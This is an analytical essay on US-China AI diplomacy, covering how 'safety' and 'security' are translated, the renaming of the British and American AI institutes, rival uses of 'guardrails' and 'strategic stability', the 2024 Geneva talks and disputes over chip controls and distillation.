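The institute's activities justify more caution than its name does. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represented China in international discussions and showed few signs of testing models itself, although some of its members tested them. Its members are existing universities and research bodies, and several of their leading figures have warned publicly about catastrophic risks. One member, an industrial development centre under the technology ministry, had little previous connection with AI and may be there to represent development interests. Singer and colleagues conclude that the experts' concern appears genuine, but that the government probably supports the institute mostly because it wants to take part in global discussions. In September 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded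 AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new international organisation backed by China would replace the institute as the country's main body for engagement abroad.

### The British and American institutes drop "safety"

Three days after the Paris summit, on 14 February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. When the institute launched in 2023, its remit had ranged from social harms like bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI.

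The new name therefore covered only part of the original remit. The institute kept its staff, its testing of advanced models and even its abbreviation, AISI. It also continued work that a reader who knew only the new name might have expected to stop. It kept studying loss of control, which is a safety problem in the ordinary English sense because it needs no human attacker, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

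A Chinese reader might not have noticed the name change, because one standard translation of "AI Safety Institute", 人工智能安全研究所, works equally well for "AI Security Institute". A journalist in Beijing would have to add an explanation or print the English names to show the difference.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The change is visible in both Chinese and English. Lutnick complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology and remained the government's main contact for companies that volunteer their models for testing. It continued to cover the risks that are easiest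 to describe as security, which are cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its new tasks included assessing rival countries' AI systems and opposing foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome to American companies.

The change of name made diplomacy harder. Singer and colleagues list uncertainty about the American centre's future, and the administration's preference for talking about opportunity, among the obstacles to the centre's working with CnAISDA. Chinese experts had just created CnAISDA, with "safety" in its English name, largely to meet its foreign counterparts when the best-known of them dropped the word.

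American officials have also found it hard to keep political content out of security. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it measured how easily attackers could hijack them and how often they repeated what it called Chinese Communist Party narratives. CAISI's purpose was very different from the Chinese standard's, since it was not telling companies which opinions their models could express. But a Chinese official could fairly say that both governments treat a chatbot's political answers as a security matter.

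### One sentence in two translations

Suppose that a Chinese draft contains the clause 加强人工智能安全合作, "strengthen cooperation on AI *anquan*". If the American delegation translates this as "strengthen cooperation on AI safety", it would probably expect to discuss:

- methods for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities;
- ways to keep people in control of advanced systems and to shut them down;
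- reports of accidents and near misses;
- safeguards that stop a public model from helping an amateur make a weapon.

If the translation is "strengthen cooperation on AI security", the agenda looks different:

- theft of models and attacks on the computers that run them;
- the use of AI in cyberattacks, including by governments;
- military uses of AI;
- propaganda and interference in other countries' politics;
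- the supply of chips and software.

The Chinese clause covers both lists. An American official who agreed to "safety" could find at the first meeting that the Chinese side wanted to talk about export controls, and TC260's framework would support the Chinese claim that these were always part of the subject. If the Americans proposed "security", Chinese officials might expect accusations of espionage and new restrictions. Choosing "safety" does not keep censorship off the agenda either, because TC260's English text has a heading on "information and content safety".

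The choice of word could also change who attends the talks. A meeting on safety suggests scientists and testing institutes, while one on security suggests intelligence agencies, defence ministries and export-control officials, who can say much less to one another. Readers who saw Xi's remark in Shenzhen translated as "safety risks" may have formed a quite different idea of whom he wanted at the talks from those who saw "security risks".

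### Whether the shared word helps

Critics of the Chinese usage believe it lets censorship pass as safety. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, has a section titled "AI safety as political control in China". Colville makes the argument about the December 2024 pledge, which Western researchers had cited as a sign of consensus on preventing catastrophic risks. He points out that ten of its 17 signatories had contributed to the generative AI standard, so they probably understood "AI safety and security" much as the standard does. If he is right, a foreign government that praises China's commitment to AI safety may unintentionally endorse political tests for chatbots.

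The breadth of the word may also protect work on severe risks. A Chinese laboratory can study dangerous capabilities under the heading of *anquan*, which the authorities already support. The testing platforms described in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* fit this account. One, run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, checks whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP" and whether it helps with cyberattacks. CAICT's platform tests for violations of "public order and morality" and for "anti-human inclinations", which may reflect concern about losing control of AI. Nobody has shown that the researchers chose the word as cover. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of Chinese safety tests is sometimes unclear, but some of the tests measure what a British or American institute would want to know.

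These two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Sheehan and Singer accept that content control dominates the binding rules, and Colville supports dialogue on catastrophic risks. But the word "safety" in a Chinese text does not show whether it refers to content control or to work on catastrophic risks. A foreign institute can find out by asking for the list of tests. It could then compare results on biological weapons and leave out the questions about Taiwan.

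Naming a specific danger avoids some of the problem. In Munich in February 2026, scholars from Tsinghua CISS discussed the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups with the Brookings Institution, under the heading of AI and international security (国际安全). The English word used was "security", although much of the practical work of preventing such misuse, such as stopping a model from explaining how to make a pathogen, is what AI companies call "safety". Other terms need clearer definitions before the two sides can use them this way. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI "loss of control" (失控) in Chinese writing, although the phrase already appears in Chinese policy.

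## "Race", "guardrails" and "strategic stability": words for managing rivalry

"Guardrails" is easier to translate than *anquan*. The Chinese word, 护栏 (*hulan*), also means a roadside barrier, and officials in both countries have used it as a metaphor for keeping a tense relationship from crashing, though they have disagreed about what the guardrails should prevent.

### What Biden proposed

In a video meeting with Xi Jinping on 15 November 2021, President Biden called for "commonsense guardrails" and said that competition must not veer into conflict, whether by design or by accident (White House, *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi*, 2021). The American readout, reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *US-China governments, Virtual Summit between Xi Jinping and Joseph Biden* (2021), used the phrase "managing competition responsibly". After the two men met in Bali a year later,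 the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022) combined similar wording with a promise to "compete vigorously".

The guardrails were mostly channels between the two sides' leaders and militaries, along with rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. Meanwhile, the administration used export controls, industrial policy and alliances to protect the American lead in semiconductors and AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the diplomacy as a way to reduce misperception and manage risk while this competition continued. Washington saw no contradiction, because in its view the guardrails limited how far a dispute could escalate, not the competition itself, so it could issue a new rule on chips without breaching them.

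### Why Beijing objected

Ding Gang, a senior editor at the party newspaper People's Daily, objected almost immediately to the word "competition". In Global Times' *Biden's 'guardrails' need true test* (2021), he wrote that China did not fear competition but was reluctant to define the relationship by it, because Washington treated its own interests and rules as international ones. He contrasted the offer of guardrails with recent American measures, including a law Biden had signed four days before the video meeting to deny new licences to telecoms equipment from companies judged to be security threats. Ding also counted over 900 Chinese entities and individuals on American sanctions lists and more than 300 anti-China bills in Congress. The bills are weaker evidence than the sanctions, because most bills never become law.

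Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, made a different objection in March 2023, a month after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China Daily (2023) reports that he said "establishing guardrails" simply meant China should not respond in words or action when slandered or attacked. His Chinese phrase, 打不还手、骂不还口, which Tencent News printed beside the English, is blunter and means roughly "don't hit back when beaten, don't answer back when cursed". According to Asia Business Daily's *US Warns of Collision if Brakes Not Applied*, he added that no number of guardrails would prevent a crash if the United States did not brake.

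Xi had already used the word in a different sense. He called the basic norms of international relations and the three joint communiqués the most important "guardrail and safety net", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali* (2022). The communiqués, issued between 1972 and 1982, include the American undertakings on Taiwan that Beijing cites most often. Magnier, in *Xi-Biden summit*, reports that when Americans asked Wang Yi about military guardrails in October 2023, he "scoffed" and replied that the best one would be for Washington to keep its commitments on Taiwan. Washington meant guardrails to work after something had gone wrong between the two militaries, while Beijing wanted them to restrain American policy beforehand.

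Not all Chinese experts shared this usage. In Caixin (2024), the Tsinghua scholar Yan Xuetong called for new guardrails after Trump's election victory and stressed communication channels to reduce misunderstandings, much as Biden's officials had.

### Seat belts for speeding drivers

A safety device can encourage the risks it protects against, an effect economists call moral hazard. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) attributes this reasoning to Chinese leaders. A driver who trusts the seat belt may drive faster, and American forces that trust a hotline may operate more boldly near China. The paper is summarising what experts think Chinese leaders believe, and it quotes no Chinese official making the comparison. Kurt Campbell, Biden's deputy secretary of state, describes the same belief in *The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), but uses the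 image of a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, comes close to it in Asia Times, which quotes him complaining that the Americans want China to ensure their "so-called 'security'" while they challenge China.

China's use of the existing channels partly fits this account. Freeman and McFarland recall that Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. After the balloon incident in 2023, China's defence ministry refused a call from the US defence secretary, saying Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". But the military telephone link worked in the autumn of 2020, when Beijing feared an American attack and wanted to know whether one was coming.

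The seat-belt argument is not the only explanation for the unanswered calls. Freeman and McFarland also note that some Chinese strategists regard a crisis as a source of leverage, and that Chinese officials below the top leadership have little authority to speak to foreigners during one. Officials without that authority would not answer even if they rejected the seat-belt argument.

American officials and analysts reply that China takes dangerous risks too. Campbell describes a Chinese fighter that flew within ten feet of an American bomber at night in October 2023. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Magnier, says China would not carry out such intercepts if it were worried about managing crises. The Americans also point to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times and agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent collisions at sea. Crisis Group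 says such mechanisms can lower the odds of a conflict neither government wants but cannot guarantee restraint.

This is a good case for having the channels, but it does not fully answer the Chinese objection. To answer it fully, American officials would have to show that their forces would patrol just as close to China without the channels. Chinese officials who reject the channels have offered little in their place that Washington could accept. Richard Maude argues in Asia Society's *Beijing's rejection of "guardrails" in relations with the United States* that respecting all of China's "core interests" would mean treating Taiwan and the South China Sea as Beijing's internal affairs, which no American administration could accept.

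The seat-belt argument is weaker for AI accidents than for reconnaissance flights off the Chinese coast. The United States conducts those flights, but both countries build advanced AI, and either could cause an accident that harms the other. A channel for reporting such accidents would therefore protect China from American mistakes and from false accusations after its own. The argument would be somewhat stronger if American officials treated the channel as a reason to take greater risks with AI or to tighten restrictions on China.

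### Xi's formula and Wang Yi's explanation

By May 2026 it was Xi who was proposing to keep the rivalry within bounds. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he described "constructive strategic stability" in four short phrases. Wang Yi expanded on them the next day, in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026):

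- **Positive stability** has cooperation as its mainstay. Neither country can cut the other out or prosper without it.
- **Healthy stability** keeps competition "within proper limits" and prevents a zero-sum game. Competition should not define the relationship, and each side should aim to outdo itself.
- **Constant stability** means manageable differences and consistent policies, so that relations are not "like a roller coaster".
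- **Lasting stability** rules out war. Both sides must abide by the three communiqués and respect each other's political systems, core interests and "right to development".

Wang introduced this list as China's own understanding of the phrase. He mentioned the communiqués and the right to development when explaining the fourth part, but Xi's short definition does not include them. The White House fact sheet adopted the phrase without defining it.

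In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Liu compares the two accounts and concludes that Washington wanted managed trade and economic calm, while Beijing wanted managed competition and political caution from Washington. The White House described a new Board of Trade and Board of Investment as the cornerstone of the agreement and left Taiwan out of its fact sheet, whereas Wang made Taiwan central to whether relations would be stable.

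The phrase was not entirely new to American officials. In February, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that relations had reached "a sort of strategic stability", according to The Sun Daily's *US-China relations reach strategic stability, says Rubio* (2026). He used the term modestly, explaining that both countries had concluded an all-out trade war would be deeply damaging, although disagreements remained, according to IANS's *Rubio says US-China ties at 'strategic stability', flags supply chain risks*. This complicates the claim in the German Marshall Fund's *Beijing Wrote the Script* that the White House had probably mistaken a loaded Chinese formula for boilerplate. The White House could instead have had Rubio's meaning in mind, although his remark does not show where Xi's phrase came from.

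Arms-control specialists use a third meaning, in which strategic stability exists when neither side can gain by striking first, usually because each could still retaliate after an attack. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* observes that the new formula concerns politics and economics as much as the military balance.

Analysts also disagree about whether the phrase marks an improvement. Nye, in *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference*, compares it with earlier Chinese labels for the relationship, including the "constructive strategic partnership" of 1997 and the "new type of major-country relations" that Xi proposed in 2013. The 2026 label is the first to make stability the leading idea, and Nye calls it a downgrade from a partner to a rival that Beijing intends only to manage. Wang still called cooperation the mainstay, so the downgrade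 is clearer in the label than in his explanation. The German Marshall Fund instead emphasises Beijing's diplomatic gain, because Trump accepted this label while the Obama administration never accepted the 2013 one. These views can both be right, since Beijing may expect less from Washington than it did in 1997 and still value American agreement to a Chinese description of the relationship.

### Do chip restrictions exceed "proper limits"?

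In the arms-control sense of stability, the AI systems that matter most are those that could help one side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces or disable their command systems. An ordinary restriction on chip sales would not in itself breach stability in that sense, but in Rubio's sense it would become a problem if it set off another trade war. The Trump administration seems to have kept chips separate from the new arrangements. Liu notes that the Board of Trade appears to cover "non-sensitive goods", which would leave out advanced semiconductors, AI and export controls.

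Wang did not mention chips, but his definition gives Beijing more grounds to object to restrictions on them. A Chinese official can argue that withholding the hardware for advanced AI denies China its right to development and turns competition into a zero-sum game. In Bali, Xi had already criticised "a technology war" alongside trade wars and decoupling. Nye expects Beijing to present future export controls as American breaches of the agreed formula. ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop 'Constructive Strategic Stability')* similarly warns that Chinese media and analysts will call any unwelcome American action "destabilizing".

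American officials could likewise cite the wording against Chinese controls on rare earths. They could point to Wang's calls for fair competition in compliance with rules and for consistent policies, or to the phrase "fairness and reciprocity", which the White House added. The two governments have not defined "proper limits" or chosen anyone to decide when a measure exceeds them, so the phrase cannot settle the dispute over chips.

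Washington has both loosened and tightened its restrictions on chips. During the May summit, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's second most powerful chip, the H200. The November rules on remote access tightened restrictions, but Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen, which shows that Beijing can call a restriction a breach without ending the talks.

The formula may also give officials cover to cooperate. A China-US Focus commentary suggests work on military AI risks, misuse of AI by non-state actors and protecting critical infrastructure. It proposes that governments could later take up results from unofficial talks.

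### "AI guardrails" and the American lead

"Guardrails" came up again in the same week of May 2026, this time meaning limits on AI systems, such as Treasury Secretary Bessent's protocol against misuse by criminals and terrorists. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that the immediate worry was Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that had exposed serious flaws in widely used software.

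Qin's objection hardly applies to guardrails of this kind, because keeping a model away from criminals does not require China to put up with American pressure in silence. But Bessent tied the proposal to American superiority. He said it was "of utmost importance" to keep the lead over China, and that he did not think there would be talks on AI if China were ahead. In The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026), he called the Chinese "substantially behind us" and said that Washington would apply "US best practices, US values" and then "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official willing to discuss criminals and terrorists could reasonably wonder whether he was also being asked to accept American rules.

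Bessent believed that the American lead made Beijing willing to talk. But Hu Bo of Peking University, whom Freeman and McFarland cite on military hotlines, argues that Washington and Moscow could build such mechanisms because their forces were roughly balanced, and that China's weaker position makes it less able to be open. Both claims could be true of different kinds of talks, because a country that is behind may want to learn about the leader's technology while refusing to reveal much about its own.

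Some Americans think this is what happened in the earlier AI talks. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, the former State Department official Melanie Hart says Beijing used the Biden-era meetings mainly to gather information and often sent diplomats without technical expertise. She still favours talking to China, and proposes judging its seriousness by whether it sends technical experts. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China while in government, recommends a narrow dialogue on AI safety combined with "maximum pressure on export controls", and presents the pressure as the way to make Beijing negotiate seriously. A Chinese reader would probably recognise this as the arrangement Qin complained about.

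### How each side talks about a race

Bessent treated AI as a race with a leader and a follower. In Semafor, he called the United States and China "AI superpowers" but the United States "the undisputed leader in the world". This language is useful at home, where he had to reassure critics that the United States would not lose its advantage by talking to China, but it also signals to Beijing that Washington intends to stay ahead.

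Chinese officials also use the image of a race, often to complain about unfair play. In the remarks that Tencent News printed, Qin compared the two countries to Olympic runners, one of whom keeps trying to trip the other instead of running his best. Xi said in Bali that competition should help each side become "one's better self", and Wang said similarly in 2026 that its purpose was to outdo oneself. By this reasoning, chip controls are an attempt to trip a competitor, though many American officials would describe them as a refusal to sell a rival technology that would help it compete.

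China's gentler language is weak evidence that it does not want to win the AI race, because in 2017 its government set a target of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Xiao, writing at Tsinghua University, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race directly damages safety work. It rewards speed, makes sharing information politically risky and worsens the security dilemma. Xiao is particularly concerned about accidents, because a government that already thinks in terms of a race may mistake a malfunction for an attack. Xiao proposes managing shared risks separately from the competition over capabilities, starting with small steps such as exchanges on safety testing and joint or parallel exercises. Biden's officials had made much the same separation when they offered guardrails.

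### The word, the speaker or the policy

Xi used the word "guardrails" in Bali and Yan called for them in 2024, so the word itself was not the obstacle. The speaker may have mattered more. Clarke (2026) points out that Beijing now wants guardrails after showing little interest in them for much of Biden's term. Xi's "competition within proper limits" also sounds like Biden's responsible competition. Reactive devaluation would predict such a change once the proposal was Beijing's own.

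But the proposals differed. Biden's guardrails would have limited what followed an incident, while Xi's formula, as Wang explains it, also limits the policies each side may pursue beforehand. Circumstances had changed too. Clarke argues that Chinese leaders once believed time was on their side but now see a declining United States as more willing to use force. In his view, this gives them a stronger reason to want predictability. The events of May 2026 therefore cannot show how Beijing would have received Biden's proposal under a Chinese name.

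American policy explains more of the objection than the word "guardrails" does. From Ding's list in 2021 to Wang's reply about Taiwan in 2023, Chinese speakers kept returning to what Washington was doing while it offered guardrails. They objected to restraining their own response while the United States remained free to add pressure, and a different word would not have changed that. Even so, Beijing accepted a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, with the American chip controls still in place. Given Beijing's record with military hotlines, that is a limited concession until one government uses the channel in an emergency and the other answers.

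## Why safety proposals sound like containment when technology is being restricted

The United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips for nineteen months when the two governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation wanted to discuss the dangers of AI and regarded the restrictions as a separate matter. The Chinese delegation disagreed, and Chinese officials have continued to link the two subjects.

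### The Geneva talks

The American and Chinese governments described the agenda differently before their first meeting on AI. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) announced an exchange of views on "the risks of advanced AI systems". According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese foreign ministry added global governance and "other issues of respective concern", a phrase broad enough to include chips. *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, 2024) quotes an American official who promised only an exchange of views on technical risks and expected no joint statement. The two sides also planned to explain how they defined "risk" and "safety".

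No joint statement followed, and China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports no concrete decisions either. Each government published its own readout. The White House text and the Chinese one, in the English of CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), compare as follows:

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
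|---|---|---|
| Subject | "AI risk and safety" | AI risks, global governance and "other issues of concern" |
| Mood | "candid and constructive" | "in-depth, professional and constructive" |
| What AI should be | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "beneficial, safe and fair" |
| International rules | A "global consensus" on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A framework and standards with broad consensus, and the United Nations as "main channel" |
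| Complaint | "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression on China" |
| Reason to keep talking | "responsibly managing competition" | The "important consensus" of the two presidents in San Francisco |

The American text left out China's protest about restrictions, and the Chinese text left out the American accusation that China was misusing AI. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) points out that the White House never explained the accusation. Geopolitechs took it to refer to surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and thought the approaching American election was one reason to include it. China was the only country the White House named, so Chinese officials could conclude that Washington counted China among the risks.

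Some translations softened the Chinese complaint. CGTN wrote of a "solemn position" on "repression", while Geopolitechs translated the same words as a "stern stance" on "pressure". The Chinese word for what they called "repression" or "pressure" is 打压 (*daya*), which combines the verbs for hitting and pressing down. Here it means deliberately holding China back, whereas an American could read "pressure" as ordinary diplomacy.

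### Who came to Geneva

Two technology officials led the American team. Tarun Chhabra was responsible for technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department, which housed the new American AI Safety Institute, also sent officials. The same department had written the chip controls, so the Chinese delegates were facing officials from the department whose restrictions they had come to protest.

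Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, although the ministry's arms control department normally negotiates on global AI governance. Geopolitechs inferred from this choice that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of US-China relations, as it had seen earlier talks on climate change, and that AI safety came second. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* interprets the delegation the same way. The American team had come to discuss a set of dangers with other specialists, but a diplomat responsible for the whole relationship had good reason to bring up chips, and might have had to explain himself at home if he had not.

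The choice does not show that Beijing was indifferent to AI risk. Yang brought officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator, all of which help make Chinese AI policy. An arms control official might also have raised the restrictions, since the foreign ministry objects to them in many settings.

In the months before Geneva, Geopolitechs found that American specialists mainly wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons, while Chinese specialists wanted to know where American export controls would stop. Some of the Chinese specialists also thought that China was already ahead in regulation, because its companies had to watermark AI output and pass safety assessments, while American companies relied largely on voluntary commitments. From that point of view,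 Washington was imposing binding limits on Chinese companies but few on its own.

### From a shared risk to a chip restriction

The American argument for chip controls begins with dangers that Chinese officials also recognise:

1. An advanced model could help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a power grid.
2. Models tend to become more capable as developers use more computation to train them, so the amount of computation is a rough measure of the danger.
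3. Computation on this scale requires large numbers of advanced chips, and American law can reach most of those chips because they depend on American technology.
4. A government can therefore reduce the danger by supervising the developers it trusts and withholding chips from those it does not.

Policy researchers call the general idea compute governance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* names it as one of two main origins of the American controls on AI. A Chinese official can agree with the first three steps and still find that the fourth is aimed at his country.

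American policy made the link between AI safety and export restrictions easy to see by using the same computing threshold for both. In October 2023, President Biden ordered American companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. His order cited the dangers of biological and other weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. In January 2025, his Commerce Department used the same threshold to decide which models' weights needed an export licence. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) The administration again cited weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and added mass surveillance.

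The timing strengthened the association for anyone in Beijing who followed American policy. Washington tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023, less than two weeks before Biden signed that order. Two days after he signed it, American and Chinese officials were at Bletchley Park discussing the same dangers.

According to Project Syndicate, many Chinese specialists saw the American negotiating strategy as disingenuous, or as "a gambit to lock China into second place". They regarded the risks as abstract or distant, while the controls were already hurting Chinese companies.

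### The rule of January 2025

The January 2025 rule controlled model weights and also limited how many advanced chips companies could send to most countries, partly to prevent Chinese firms from obtaining the chips through third parties. Biden's officials announced it on 13 January, a week before he left office.

Two days later, China Daily's *AI curbs show Biden's rejection of cooperation* (2025) used the Geneva talks as evidence of bad faith. It accused the administration of having "gone through the motions" of cooperating and of pushing AI in the opposite direction from what it had agreed in Geneva. It said the two sides had agreed to promote AI on the basis of "safety, reliability and controllability". Neither government's readout mentions such an agreement. The phrase closely resembles an older Chinese slogan, so China Daily seems to have presented China's own position as a shared one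 and then accused Washington of abandoning it.

The paper's wider complaint was fairer, because American officials had described AI as a problem that both countries needed to discuss, then eight months later announced a sweeping restriction that Beijing had no part in designing. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule. It left many earlier chip controls in place.

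### "Overstretching" national security

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the January rule with a stock phrase, accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", and said it was using export controls to "maliciously suppress China" (Global Times, *AI is humanity's common asset*, 2025). *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that Xi made the same charge at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The short Chinese form, 泛安全化 (*fan anquanhua*), adds a prefix meaning "broad" or "general" and an ending like the English "-isation" to *anquan*.

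Both governments accept that some goods are security matters, but they disagree about where the category ends. Nobody in Beijing expects the United States to sell China missile guidance systems. Advanced AI chips are harder to classify, because a company can use the same chip to train a shopping assistant or a model that plans cyberattacks. American officials give most weight to the risk of cyberattacks, while Chinese officials focus more on the commercial uses. Because Beijing also claims a right to development, Chinese officials can see even a restriction with a genuine security purpose as wrong in itself.

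Beijing also defines national security very broadly. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in a September 2026 essay that "hostile forces" could use AI to threaten "our political, institutional, and ideological security". A government that treats ideology as a security matter is in a weak position to complain that others define security too broadly. Chinese officials could answer that their political rules for chatbots mostly bind services inside China, while American export controls bind foreigners, but that answer does not cover China's controls on rare earths, which affect manufacturers around the world.

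### Distillation as a grievance

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a second model to imitate its answers. The second model can acquire some of the first one's abilities at much lower cost, and the developer doesn't need access to the first one's weights. Supporters of chip controls worry that a developer short of chips could use distillation to make up for part of the shortage.

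The dispute grew during 2026. In April, a Chinese spokesperson called American claims about AI laboratories' intellectual property "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). In July, after senior American officials threatened sanctions over distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce accused them of "AI hegemonism" in *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement*. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가* by the Korean outlet OhmyNews. The article notes that the matter had until then been closer to a quarrel between companies over technology and terms of service.

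China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), which dealt largely with that change. The ministry called distillation "a normal technical and commercial matter" and objected that Washington was using its security agencies to protect the interests of particular companies. It also complained about "broad geographic restrictions" in the user agreements of some American AI companies. Anthropic, for example, has barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities from using its models, wherever they operate.

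The ministry had a point about double standards, since American developers also use distillation and, according to the ministry, their own research reports show them distilling Chinese models. But these Chinese models are open-source and their owners invite others to use them, whereas the American companies sell access on terms that forbid distillation. The ministry argued in July that some Chinese models came out very soon after American ones. This is weak evidence against distillation, because a developer could have trained on the answers of an earlier American model.

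There is also a safety argument against this copying, since a developer who copies a model's skill at finding software flaws does not automatically copy the training that makes it refuse to help an intruder. Beijing did not respond to that argument. It was easier to ignore because the accusation came from three American security agencies two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, and so looked like preparation for sanctions. The ministry threatened countermeasures if sanctions came, but in the same reply offered "constructive and professional discussions" in the AI dialogue the two presidents had already agreed to hold.

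### Chip controls as a safety measure

Many Americans who support the controls believe the safety argument for them. They reason that developers in a close race cut corners. In a 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his fear of a race and his support for export controls "aren't really opposed". In a June 2026 essay, he listed chip controls and laws requiring AI companies to be more open as early steps to prepare for powerful AI.

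Anthropic developed the argument in May 2026, in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which calls on democracies to keep their lead. According to Domino Theory's summary of the safety part, if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush out products with less testing, and both governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Chhabra, who had helped lead the American team in Geneva, later joined Anthropic. In his Senate testimony (Chhabra, 2025), he called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. His career also shows why Chinese officials find it hard to separate AI safety from chip restrictions. He argued in Washington for keeping chips from China within about eighteen months of discussing AI safety with Chinese officials in Geneva.

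The argument works only if the leader uses its advantage to be careful. A lead gives a company time for more testing, but the company may use that time to extend the lead. Sceptics can cite a Fox News interview from May 2026 in which Trump said it was "a little hard" to propose guardrails to China "when we are competing with each other", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. He claimed a large American lead in the same interview, so the lead had not removed the pressure to compete. Keeping chips from China also does not reduce competition among American companies.

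### Tighter or looser

The plan for a new dialogue in 2026 divided American specialists over what to do with the chip controls. Chris McGuire, a former official who wants a narrow safety dialogue alongside maximum pressure on chips, told Politico that a bigger lead would let the United States develop the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. He also suspects that Beijing sees American interest in talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up.

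Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group replied that Anthropic had not explained how deeper safety talks would survive "sharper competitive denial". He argued that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes would make technical discussions harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations called the controls "an act of aggression". He noted that they had not stopped China from building powerful AI and suggested loosening them in exchange for a safety agreement.

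Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked on KPBS how safety cooperation would work in practice if Washington wanted it from China while denying China the computing power for the most advanced models. The two governments could still warn each other about an accident, or compare methods for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, without trading any chips. Joint research on the most advanced systems would be much harder, since one side would be trying to keep the other from building them.

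The record gives both camps some support. China's complaint in Geneva fits McGuire's view that Beijing uses safety talks to seek relief from restrictions. It fits Triolo's view just as well, because the restrictions took up time that the Americans wanted to spend on safety. Official AI safety talks then stopped for two years, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The controls were probably not the only cause, since Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about resuming the talks. By the time Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue, Washington had approved limited exports of the H200 chip but still withheld more advanced ones. The approvals may have helped, but the Americans also had a separate reason to talk because they had become worried about models such as Mythos.

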